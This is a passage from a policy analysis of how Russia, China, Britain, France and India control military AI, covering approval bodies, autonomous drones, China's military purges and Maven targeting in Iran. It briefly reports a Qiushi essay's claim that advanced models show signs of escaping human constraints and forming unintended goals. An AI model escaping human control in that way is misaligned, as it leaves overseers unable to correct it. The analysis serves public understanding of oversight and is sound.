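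The ministry tries out AI tools that its rules don't yet allow through a procedure it calls a "military-technical experiment". During the experiment it can restrict who uses the tool, confine the tool to a separate part of the network and impose other limits. It then assesses the risks and writes requirements for wider use. Shcherbinin also said that all such tools go through legal and technical checks and need the agreement of the relevant departments, according to Kommersant's *В Минобороны рассказали о режиме военно-технических экспериментов* (2026).

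This is the closest publicly described Russian procedure to the Pentagon's senior review, and it sensibly lets officials learn how a tool behaves before they write permanent rules for it. But Shcherbinin did not say who can refuse a tool or what result would end an experiment. His examples were both office tools, a language model on a closed network that looks up regulations and a system for handling documents that are restricted but not secret. More than 1,400 people used the document system in one day, according to the military television channel Zvezda's *Щербинин* (2026). He did not make clear whether the same procedure covers the targeting software. The risk there is greater than with a search tool, because a combat trial can kill the wrong people before anyone has written the requirements.

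### A drone that seems to need no operator

The strongest evidence of autonomy in Russian weapons comes from the V2U, a drone that Bondar thinks is probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists examined intercepted V2Us and found a computer powerful enough to run image recognition, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. In combat, the drones flew through jamming, chose targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. Bondar reports that Russia kept using and changing the V2U despite civilian casualties.

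Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons look reckless, but the drone's missing parts are physical evidence that other experts can check. Bondar compared Ukrainian accounts with Russian documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and the views of foreign specialists. It is much harder to learn from a wreck what the drone's software was programmed to attack and who approved it.

If Bondar is right, nobody can recall a V2U after launch, so negative control has to come from its programming and from the officer who decides where to send it. Russian diplomats have declined to define meaningful human control, so they could say that this qualifies. Critics could reasonably reply that a person who picks an area but cannot see or stop the attack has very little control.

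The way Russia acquires drones also delays control from the top. Civilian engineers and volunteers often build a design first, and the state pays for mass production once the design has worked in battle. Bondar gives the Molniya drone as an example. The government avoids paying for many failures this way, but its first serious chance to examine a weapon may come after soldiers have used it.

### What is decreed, announced and known to work

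| Arrangement | Formal basis | What outsiders know of its operation |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential commission | Decree, February 2026 | It met in May and July, mainly on civilian matters |
| National AI headquarters | Putin's call, November 2025 | Nothing that clearly separates it from the commission |
| Ten-year digital plan | The defence minister's approval | Officials have described its aims and some appointments |
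| Svod | The defence minister's order, December 2025 | The ministry reports some use in all six groupings |
| Targeting software | Announced in November 2026 | The ministry reports combat trials but no results |
| V2U drone | No published approval | Intercepted drones point to operation without an operator |

For most of these arrangements, the only source on whether the ministry carried out its orders is the ministry itself. Putin and Belousov presumably see more than the public does, but they have a similar problem, because an official told to finish by September has a strong incentive to report that he did. American leaders have the same problem, but GAO publishes its audit findings. No comparable public audit of Russian military AI appears to exist.

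### The case against foreign models

Putin argues that depending on foreign AI endangers Russia's defence. On 10 April 2026 he said that Russia could "guarantee security and defense capabilities" only with its own language models, according to TASS's *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress*. TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models* reports that he wants Russian companies to carry out every stage of development so that Russian engineers control all of a model's parameters. In November 2025 he said that defence, the security services and public administration must rely exclusively on domestic AI.

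He is right about models that run on a foreign company's servers, because the company or its government could cut off access in a war. But Bondar finds that Russian developers mostly adapt open-weight models, including Mistral and Meta's Llama from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. Anyone can download and run these models, and their makers cannot switch off a copy on a Russian military network.

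Downloaded models carry other risks. Their makers could stop releasing new versions, or a model could contain a hidden flaw that Russian testers miss. Training a model in Russia would reduce the risk of deliberate sabotage, though engineers can also overlook faults in models they trained themselves. The model would probably also be weaker. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025), a critical account of Russian policy, describes the country as behind in both language models and supercomputers. An adapted Chinese model may give a commander a more accurate translation of an intercepted message than a Russian one would.

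Putin's argument is stronger for hardware, because every new drone needs another processor, while a downloaded model can be copied without limit. Bondar's report counts 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from companies based in the United States. American companies accounted for about 69% of the memory and 57% of the processors, while China supplied less than 9% of all the components. The recovered systems may not be typical of the rest of Russia's arsenal. So far, sanctions have not stopped Russia from getting these parts.

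The defence ministry is also trying to depend less on Russian suppliers. Shcherbinin told Kommersant that it used to leave all new software to defence companies and now wants to develop the most necessary programs itself. That would give Belousov more control over changes and repairs. But the software would not necessarily be "sovereign" in Putin's sense, because the ministry's programmers could build on a foreign model as easily as a company's can. Unless Belousov asks which model a system uses, he could approve it as Russian without knowing that its core is foreign.

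## China: the Central Military Commission and party control

The Chinese Communist Party commands the armed forces through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The commission decides strategy, appointments, equipment and spending. China's defence ministry, unlike Russia's, works mainly on diplomacy and public relations, according to the South China Morning Post's *What is China’s Central Military Commission and why is it so powerful?* The People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the party first and the state second. By autumn 2026 Xi had removed five of the six generals who joined him on the commission in 2022, which left very few people at the top to supervise the PLA's growing use of AI.

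### What Xi must approve

China formally has two Central Military Commissions, one formed by the party's Central Committee and the other elected by the national legislature, normally with the same members. A more serious split lasted from 2002 to 2004, when Jiang Zemin still chaired the commission after handing the party leadership to Hu Jintao, and an officer could reasonably have asked which of them spoke for the party.

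Xi relies on the "chairman responsibility system", under which the chairman commands the armed forces and decides every major military question. The constitution has contained the principle since 1982, but the military press began to promote it only in late 2014. Mulvenon's *The Yuan Stops Here* describes how the press contrasted this with an earlier "vice-chairman responsibility system", which implied that Jiang and Hu had been figureheads while generals ran the army. Xi had the principle added to the party's charter in 2017.

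Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* draws on a Chinese journal article about the commission's unpublished work rules. The chairman must approve troop operations, senior appointments, military budgets and the development of major weapons. He signs every official document the commission issues. The vice chairmen assist him and need his permission even to leave Beijing to inspect troops.

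Three mechanisms are supposed to make this work. Lower party organisations must ask for instructions and report back on what they did, inspectors check that they obeyed, and an information service sends verified facts to the top. On paper, Xi's system therefore settles who decides and what they are told much better than most leaders' systems do. Snape notes, however, that too many requests for instructions can cause backlogs.

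Saunders (2026) argues in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* that Xi claimed the right to make all military decisions but at first respected many of the army's institutional interests in practice. Many scholars had assumed a tacit bargain in which the army gave the party political loyalty in return for some freedom in military matters. Saunders thinks the latest purges may have ended this bargain.

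### A commission of two

| Member from 2022 | Main role | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | In office |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice chairman | Lost his seat in August, expelled in September |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Expelled in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from 2023 | Dismissed in 2023 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Lost his seat in August, expelled in September |
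| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Lost his posts in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice chairman |

The defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu on 24 January 2026. They formally left the state commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). On 29 October the Central Committee promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top leadership group. He was still the commission's only member besides Xi, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Xi does not appear to have added anyone to the commission by early December.

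The party says Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli took huge bribes, formed "self-serving cliques" and were disloyal to it. Its statement, published in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), also claims that the fight against corruption has made the army more effective in combat. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, the political scientist Thomas Christensen calls the corruption charge a "red herring" because bribery had long been normal throughout the army. He suspects that Xi saw Zhang as a political threat or blamed him for slow progress, but outsiders do not know which.

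The purge went far below the commission. Between 2022 and early 2026, 101 senior officers lost their posts or disappeared, which affected about 52% of the army's 176 top positions, according to Taylor Fravel's analysis for CSIS. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that many of their replacements are only acting commanders. An acting commander who hopes for promotion has a reason not to tell Beijing that a new AI system does not work.

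Analysts disagree about how much the empty seats matter. Joel Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, wrote in the CSIS collection that the commission was no longer an effective decision-making body. Snape answers such arguments by saying that the generals had already lost most of their power to constrain Xi. Xi is commander-in-chief of the Joint Operations Command Centre, which gives him a direct channel to the forces, and earlier reforms put more warfighting expertise in the five regional theatre commands.

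Snape is probably right about who decides, but supervision also takes people with time to read reports and question officers. Twenty-nine bodies answer to the commission: five theatre commands, four services, four support forces and 16 departments. Six generals could have divided them at about five each, but Zhang Shengmin would have to watch all 29, and he has never commanded troops in the field.

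Xi has moved faster to restore discipline in the military than to restore its operational planning. In July he appointed a new head of its top anti-corruption body, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026). In August the Joint Staff Department, which leads operational planning, still had no chief. Discipline inspectors can find out whether an officer took bribes to buy a targeting program, but they are not trained to judge whether the program mistakes fishing boats for warships.

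### The bodies that handle AI

In April 2024 Xi abolished the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and network units. Its parts became the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the new Information Support Force, which runs and defends the army's networks. The defence ministry said the commission would command the new force directly, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body.

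The Information Support Force probably matters most for AI that advises commanders, because such software depends on shared networks and data. In *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, Wuthnow (2025) infers from the force's mission that it will push for wider use of AI in processing data and making decisions. No published rule gives the force power to approve or refuse other units' AI systems.

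Wuthnow thinks Xi abolished the older force because it was an extra layer of management that kept him from seeing sensitive programmes. He speculates that its leaders may not have told Xi enough about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. But the change also left the commission with three forces to supervise instead of one. In 2025, Wuthnow already doubted that the commission could manage them, because Xi was only a part-time chairman and no other member had high-tech expertise.

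Other bodies under the commission also have a role in military AI. The Joint Staff Department plans operations and would use much of the decision-support software. The Equipment Development Department oversees weapons purchases, and a science and technology commission guides long-term research. China has not published a review process like the Pentagon's senior review, so outsiders cannot tell which of these bodies, if any, could block an autonomous weapon.

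Purchasing records suggest that the PLA buys much of its AI without Xi's review. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collects more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests it examines had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Xi must approve major weapons, but the PLA acquires AI largely through experiments too small to need his approval. The published requests leave out secret projects, which may get more attention from senior leaders.

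### The link to civilian AI policy

The State Council (China's cabinet) and its ministries run most civilian AI policy. The main 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to a model on a closed military network. As party leader, Xi sits at the top of both the civilian and military systems, but few officials below him have authority over both.

Suppliers connect the two systems more directly. State-owned companies still lead in military AI contracts, but smaller and newer companies now play a substantial part, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The party has for years promoted cooperation between civilian companies and the military under the name "military-civil fusion", but CSET says it is unclear whether that policy caused the change.

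Civilian models have also entered the command system. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA request for software that would use DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. As in Russia, the model's maker could not switch off the army's copy. A Chinese company would also find it much harder than Anthropic did to publicly refuse the military and then sue the government.

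### Zhou Enlai's Central Special Committee

China has joined its civilian and military systems at the top before. In November 1962 Mao Zedong approved a special committee to speed up work on the atomic bomb. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it, and the other members were seven vice-premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank. The hundreds of factories, laboratories and universities working on the project belonged to many ministries and provinces, which competed for scarce steel, chemicals and engineers. The committee could settle a dispute over these resources in one meeting because the officials who controlled them were members.

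China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, less than two years later. The committee was only partly responsible, because the party had decided to build a bomb in 1955 and scientists had done much of the work before 1962. The committee decided on resources and schedules, but Mao and a few other leaders kept the largest decisions, including when to test. Like Stalin's committee under Beria, it was set up to produce a weapon and did not settle who could use one.

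Xi appealed to this tradition in April 2025, when he told the Politburo to develop AI through a "new whole-nation system". Chinese officials use the phrase for large state-led projects and trace the idea back to the bomb and the first satellite. Xi did not propose reviving Zhou's committee, and no senior official appears to have publicly suggested doing so for military AI. The nearest modern body is the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which was created in 2023 and publishes little about its work. Its tasks include coordinating civilian and military research.

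A new committee like Zhou's might help with shortages of advanced chips, which both the ministries and the army want. It would help less with supervision, because Zhou's officials were building one device that the army could not get anywhere else, while PLA units today ask many suppliers for thousands of different programs.

### AI as an aid to central command

Chinese officers have long hoped that better information systems would let commanders direct more. A PLA senior colonel quoted by Wuthnow wrote that commanders in past wars spent 85% of their time processing information and 15% thinking about operations. He expected networked command systems to reverse those figures.

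One purchasing request, for example, was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another was for one to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA also sees such software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. A headquarters that doubts a young commander's judgement could use the software to check his plan or to direct his drones itself.

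The same equipment could also strengthen junior officers. A 2022 Chinese article, which Wuthnow also quotes, called for moving network, space and information units down to the tactical level, because a force with too many layers of command responds slowly. Software that controls 80 aircraft works equally well in a theatre headquarters or on a ship. Who gains control depends on where the commission installs the software and what orders it gives the people using it.

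### AI as a threat to command

If a machine opened fire before anyone senior knew of the danger, a decision that the work rules reserve for Xi would be made without him. The same could happen if a junior officer acted at once on a machine's warning. Either would be a failure of negative control, and in China it would also challenge the party's monopoly on military command.

The army's newspaper, PLA Daily, has continued to insist that human commanders must make the final decision, even as enthusiasm for AI has grown. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles by keyword. The number that explicitly gave the final decision or responsibility to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the increase reflects greater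 interest in the subject.

The newspaper usually argues that only a commander can bear responsibility for war. Lim found that military reasons of this kind outnumbered references to party control by more than 20 to one. The fear that AI will escape the party's control, which outsiders often attribute to Chinese leaders, therefore rarely appears openly in the army's main newspaper. Officers can use professional language to make a political point, such as defending their own standing against both software and politicians, so the party may still be concerned.

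In November, the party's theory journal, Qiushi, published Qing Yuan's *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). The essay warns that intelligent command systems shorten the time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict. It also says that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. It calls for AI to remain "always under human control".

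Qing Yuan writes about international governance and does not mention the PLA's command systems. Qing blames export controls and exclusive groups of countries for the lack of cooperation on military AI, and proposes that governments start with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and climate warnings, and hold long-term talks on autonomous weapons. The essay is good evidence that the party lets its most authoritative journal discuss these dangers. It contains no rules for Chinese commanders and does not specify whether "human control" means control by Xi, a general or a lieutenant.

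China's diplomatic position also leaves room for some autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as lethal weapons that operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and can evolve by learning on their own. A drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off would fall outside that definition. Xi's 2024 statement with Biden is firmer but covers only nuclear weapons.

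### Does one-party rule give tighter control?

Xi's authority over the military is clear. No court can suspend his orders, no opposition party can cut his budget, and he does not have to hand power to a successor with different views after four years. Johnson (2026), in *Late Stalinism in Beijing*, writes that military command now "begins and ends with Xi personally". If he ordered the military to ground every drone that selects its own targets, nobody in the system would have legal standing to object.

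Even so, party leaders have struggled to make the army obey. In 1989 senior commanders at first opposed the use of troops against protesters in Beijing, and resistance inside the army lasted for weeks before the killings of 3 and 4 June. John Culver, a contributor to the CSIS collection, thinks Xi wants an army that would not hesitate in a similar crisis. Autonomous weapons could serve that aim. They would tighten Xi's control by removing one of the few checks on it, the chance that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

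Xi has more trouble getting honest information. Christensen warns that if generals lost their posts for doubting that the army could meet Xi's goals, their successors will pass on only good news. Xi's disciplinary regulations, issued at the end of 2025, address this problem by forbidding "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", according to Lim.

AI can make such falsehoods more convincing. Suppose an army group has 1,000 vehicles, of which 600 work, but frightened commanders report that 900 do. Planning software calculates that a landing requiring 800 vehicles would have 100 to spare, when it would actually be 200 short. An experienced chief of staff who knew the officers might have doubted their reports, but the software uses their figures as given, and its answer reaches Xi as a precise number.

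Lim found many articles in PLA Daily about poor data for AI and a growing number about faked data, but none that linked either problem to the purges. Editors may understand the connection but be unable to print it. The danger also varies by system. A program that assesses readiness or supplies depends on what nervous officers report, while one that finds submarines from sonar recordings does not.

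Some evidence suggests that the purges have already affected operations. In 2024 the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of events that angered Beijing. In 2025 the delay was 19 days in April and 12 days in December. The theatre command facing Taiwan had no commander from March to December 2025. Bonny Lin of CSIS links the delays to missing commanders, although she accepts that Beijing may have waited for political reasons.

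Wuthnow expects the damage to be temporary. The next generation of generals will be better educated and more comfortable with technology, so they may supervise AI better than the men they replace. Yang (2026), in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, expects Xi to choose loyalty over competence when he fills the commission. Both could be right if Xi promotes officers who understand the software but will not tell him when it is wrong.

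One-party rule therefore gives Xi more control over personnel than over the information he receives. He can dismiss any general, but he depends on those who remain to tell him how a weapon performs. He also has nobody to share the work with, since the commission's only other member is a career discipline inspector whose published role is to assist him. China has not disclosed who, if anyone, could give orders if a crisis began while Xi was ill or out of contact, or whether he has delegated any authority in advance.

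## Britain, France and India: control through ministers and cabinet committees

In Britain, France and India, political control over military AI rests mainly with the defence minister. All three ministers work under a prime minister and answer to parliament, but the French minister also serves a president who is head of the armed forces. Britain has published far more than the other two about which decisions officials may take themselves and which they must pass upward.

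All three governments promise responsible AI in similar words, so we learn more by following one purchase than by comparing the promises. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, describes procurement as one way states carry out their policy commitments and legal obligations. Suppose each country's army wants 200 of the same hypothetical drone. Once launched, the drone has no radio link. It searches ten square kilometres for armoured vehicles for up to 30 minutes and attacks any it finds. The Pentagon would class it as an autonomous weapon and require senior review.

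### Britain's risk ratings

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) sets out the British rules on military AI. The rules cover targeting software and planning tools as well as weapons, so they apply to many decision-support systems that the American review does not cover.

The ministry bans no type of system. It reasons that compliance depends on how a system performs a task, not on the task itself, and expects that engineers could make most concepts acceptable. A British official therefore could not refuse the drone merely because it selects its own targets, and would have to find fault with its design or the plan for using it.

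The project team first rates the ethical risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second permanent secretary, or ministers "by exception" |
| Major | A body for the whole ministry, such as its investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The service or agency concerned, which may delegate the decision |

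Paul Lincoln, then the ministry's second permanent secretary and one of its most senior civil servants, told a parliamentary committee that he had overall responsibility to ministers for carrying out the defence AI strategy, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work as intended. Suppose the Army's team first rates the drone's risk as severe because the drone could mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle. The team then adds a map boundary, a timer and software that rejects any vehicle without a gun turret. If the team trusts these safeguards, it may lower the rating to moderate, which lets the Army approve its own drone. But the turret software may be the part most likely to fail in combat.

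Britain's defence ministry says that AI in "kinetic effects", which includes weapons, merits special attention. On the most natural reading, though, a team has to refer a weapon to the ministry's central AI policy unit only when the risk is high enough that the department's leadership must take responsibility for it. The people who want the weapon therefore make the first judgement about who else must see it, as they do in the United States. But the American test depends on a fact about the weapon, whether an operator selects the target, while the British test depends on an estimate of risk.

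Other people could still slow the project. The team must take legal advice at the outset, and Britain has a treaty duty to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The Army also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, one of 17 across the defence organisations, who must make sure proper checks are in place. These officers do not test, certify or deploy systems, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). An officer who found the checks inadequate could take the matter higher, but no published rule gives the officer a veto over a particular weapon.

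After approving a system, the ministry requires units to stop using it if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone reviews it "at the appropriate level". This is a stronger duty than many governments have published. For the drone, it would mean that units launch no more, since nobody can recall one already in the air.

### When a case reaches British ministers

The ministry does not define "by exception". It says a project's ethical risk may require sending it to ministers even if its cost is too low to do so, but it gives no example and does not say who decides that a case is exceptional. In practice, the decision probably falls to the second permanent secretary, who will know which projects could embarrass a minister in Parliament.

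A defence secretary can also call in any project, but only after learning that it exists. The board of each large defence organisation must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement on the ethics of its AI, backed by evidence that auditors can check. The ministry wants its reviews of AI risk to reassure ministers and, through them, Parliament. But a yearly statement about a whole service could easily leave out one drone rated moderate risk.

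British ministers set the general policy in June 2022, when they promised "context appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". That September, a member of the House of Lords asked how officers would know which weapons were acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's AI directive, published two years later, gives officers a procedure for deciding but does not list acceptable weapons. The government has also said that it does not intend to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, but it has not formally defined the term. It is therefore unclear whether an officer who chooses a drone's search area, but can do nothing more after launch, is involved enough to meet the policy.

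The company that makes the drone's software could also refuse. In March 2026, a week after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, an MP asked whether companies under contract could be legally required to run fully autonomous lethal operations. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, replied that the ministry deals with industry "solely within agreed contractual arrangements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026). The company could therefore decline the contract or negotiate limits before signing, but its position afterwards would depend on terms that the public is unlikely to see.

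### Burnham's Cabinet committee on AI

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Its purpose is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement does not state whether the committee will deal with defence, and names no members apart from Burnham.

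The setting suggests that Burnham mainly had civilian AI in mind. He was answering questions from the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. In the transcript published in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he discussed companies that use AI to build better AI. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. His earlier AI Taskforce, launched in July, covered public services and economic growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

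The Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (May 2026) shows that the defence secretary sat on the National Security Council, which covered defence, but not on the separate committee on digital technology. Burnham took office after the list came out, but it is the best available guide to how a British government would normally divide this work.

Burnham could quickly give his committee responsibility for defence. Prime ministers create Cabinet committees at will and choose their members and remits, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. These committees can take decisions that bind the whole government, according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees* (2010), so with responsibility for defence, Burnham's committee could decide to stop the drone.

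If the specialist AI committee also covered defence, it and the National Security Council, both chaired by the prime minister, could claim authority over the same weapon. But the Council covers subjects from trade to war, and a specialist committee would have more time for AI. One of Burnham's principles for developers of advanced models is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. If the committee applied this principle to weapons, a drone without a radio link would be hard to justify, because its operators could not step in after launch.

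### France: an agency of engineers and an ethics committee

France set up its defence AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024 and placed it directly under the armed forces minister. Sébastien Lecornu, the minister at the time, planned a budget of about €300 million a year and chose Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer who had worked at Google, to lead the agency. AMIAD develops AI itself and helps the armed forces buy and use it. In January 2026 the ministry announced an agreement, run by AMIAD, that gives the forces access to models from the French company Mistral.

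AMIAD gives the French minister a large team of engineers who report to the minister and do not work for a supplier or a single service. The British and Indian ministers have fewer such engineers. When the Army claims that the drone can tell a tank from a tractor, the French minister can ask AMIAD to check. This works less well if AMIAD wrote the recognition software, because it would then be checking its own work.

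AMIAD has no publicly known power to veto a weapon. The defence procurement agency, the DGA, manages major weapons purchases and also answers to the minister. Government lawyers must review new weapons under the same treaty that binds Britain. The minister can refuse the drone, and in practice the president, who chairs the country's defence council, can too. No published rule sets out when an autonomous weapon must go to either of them.

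The minister can also consult the defence ethics committee, a group of military and civilian experts created in 2020. In April 2021 it advised France to give up fully autonomous lethal weapons, for ethical, legal and military reasons. It defined these as weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and act without military commanders assessing the situation. The committee accepted research on autonomy, partly so that France could defend itself against such weapons.

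By contrast, the committee conditionally accepted "partially autonomous" lethal weapons, which can perform some critical tasks alone, such as identifying and engaging a target. Commanders must set the mission and its limits in time and space, and the machine must not give itself a new mission.

The hypothetical drone fits the permitted category quite well, because a commander chooses the area, the time limit and the type of target. France could buy a drone that selects its own targets and still keep its promise never to use fully autonomous weapons. The drone would no longer fit the category if it could learn in flight to attack trucks as well. Critics can fairly object that the French definition mainly excludes weapons that no sensible general would want. The committee's conditions are more useful than its prohibition, because an officer can use them as checks before launch.

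### India: one minister, two councils

India's defence ministry created the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency in 2019, after a task force under the industrialist Natarajan Chandrasekaran recommended them. The defence minister chairs the council, which sets the general direction and includes the heads of the armed services and senior officials. The agency runs projects and is led by the secretary for defence production, whose main job is to increase the production of military equipment in India.

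The government set aside one billion rupees a year for the agency, roughly $12 million at 2024 exchange rates and a small fraction of AMIAD's budget. The services and the state defence research organisation also spend money on AI. With its own budget, the agency can sponsor projects and set some standards, but could not closely test every system the three services want.

The Defence Acquisition Council, chaired by the same minister, has the clearest power to refuse the drone. It must normally accept that a major purchase is necessary before the Army can seek bids. The largest contracts also go to the Cabinet Committee on Security, under the prime minister. If the minister blocked the drone, the decision would probably go through the acquisition council, and the AI council would at most give advice.

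In July 2020, during a border confrontation with China, India's acquisition council let the services make urgent purchases of up to three billion rupees each. If the government granted similar powers again and each drone cost ten million rupees, the Army could buy a batch of 200 for two billion rupees without bringing the purchase to the minister.

In October 2024 General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer, launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI. It has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. An evaluator could apply the first two by checking whether a drone still recognises a camouflaged tank or whether an enemy could feed it false images. Public descriptions do not make clear whether a system that fails may still enter service, or who would decide. India has not joined the treaty that obliges Britain and France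 to review new weapons, so it depends more on its own evaluation rules.

### Who could refuse the drone

| | Britain | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual decision | Army, ministry committee or second permanent secretary, depending on the risk rating | Minister, through the procurement agency | Defence Acquisition Council, under the minister |
| Higher refusal | Defence secretary; prime minister or Cabinet | President | Cabinet Committee on Security, for the largest contracts |
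| Can advise but not refuse | AI ethics panel; legal advisers | Defence ethics committee; apparently AMIAD | Apparently the Defence AI Council and its agency |
| No public answer | What makes a case exceptional enough for ministers | When an autonomous weapon must go to the minister or president | Whether failing the AI evaluation blocks a purchase |

### Evidence that the bodies meet, refuse or change anything

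Britain's meetings are the best documented. Its AI ethics panel, set up in 2021, had met ten times by October 2025, or two to three times a year. That is often enough to comment on policy and a few real cases, but not to examine every weapon. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) show that the panel helped to write the ministry's five ethical principles and discussed how risk assessments should deal with AI.

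Progress below that level is uneven. More than half of Britain's defence organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics by October 2025, but the Ministry of Defence described the work overall as "at a formative stage". The ministry had also promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, with the first review due by November 2026. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

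The French ethics committee changed how the government argues its case abroad. French diplomats later used the committee's distinction between full and partial autonomy at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The armed forces minister had ruled out fully autonomous weapons in 2019, before the committee existed.

Most of the evidence on India concerns finished products. In July 2022 Defence Minister Rajnath Singh presented 75 AI products for the armed forces, which shows that projects were being funded and completed. It does not show how many projects the ministry rejected, and there is little public record of the Defence AI Council's meetings.

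There appears to be no public record of any of these bodies refusing an AI weapon. Ministries have good reasons to keep refusals secret, and engineers may drop bad ideas long before a formal decision, but the public record would look the same if a body had never refused anything. As with the Pentagon's senior review, yearly totals of approvals and refusals would help show whether these bodies ever refuse a weapon.

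### A minister or a presidential staff?

Supporters of ministerial control can point out that a defence minister has the authority to refuse and runs the department that must carry out the refusal. Ministers also have to answer questions from members of parliament, as Pollard did when one asked in writing about autonomous weapons. A president's national security staff, by contrast, may shape a decision without having to explain it to the legislature. They can also be slow, as Obama's drone-strike procedure sometimes was.

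The comparison makes control by ministers look slightly better than it is, because most American decisions about autonomous weapons also stay inside the defence department. In Britain, too, unelected officials make some of the decisions. A second permanent secretary can approve a severe risk, and the defence secretary must answer for that approval even without having seen the case.

The main argument against relying on ministers is that they lack the time to review every project. In July 2026 the British government told Parliament that it was investing over £5 billion in autonomous systems over four years (UK Parliament, 2026). If the average project cost £10 million, that would pay for 500 projects, or 125 a year. A minister who spent two hours on each would need 250 hours a year, more than six full working weeks, before looking at any other AI. Ministers therefore have to let officials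 choose which cases reach them, and how officials choose matters at least as much as the minister's formal powers.

Ministers also lack technical expertise, and frequent changes of minister make this worse. Britain had four defence secretaries between May 2019 and July 2024. In India, Singh became defence minister in May 2019 and still held the post more than six years later. Long service helps a minister recognise a weak argument, but it does not teach them to interpret test results for image recognition. France's approach of having engineers report directly to the minister is the most convincing of the three, provided that someone outside AMIAD tests what it builds.

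Under ministerial control, it is clearer who must answer for a weapon than who examined it. Britain could narrow that gap by sending every weapon that selects its own targets to the defence secretary, whatever its risk rating. This would add little work, because there would be far fewer of these weapons than AI projects in general. The Army could no longer use confidence in its own safeguards as a reason not to refer the drone to the defence secretary.

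## The strategic risks of weak, late or excessive control

Military AI can harm the state that owns it. Officers may attack faster than they can check their targets, and software may push a crisis towards war. A leader could also use obedient machines against opponents at home. But if a government guards too heavily against these dangers, its forces may adopt AI late, or stand idle because orders never reach them. The fullest evidence comes from Iran, where the United States used AI in 2026 to help choose thousands of targets.

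### Maven and the first day in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command software. That was about ten times as many as they could have struck without it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

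Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map, where image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. When an officer picks a target, the software compares the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or missile that could strike it. The officer can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Officers used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Because a person still picks the target, Maven does not need the Pentagon's senior review.

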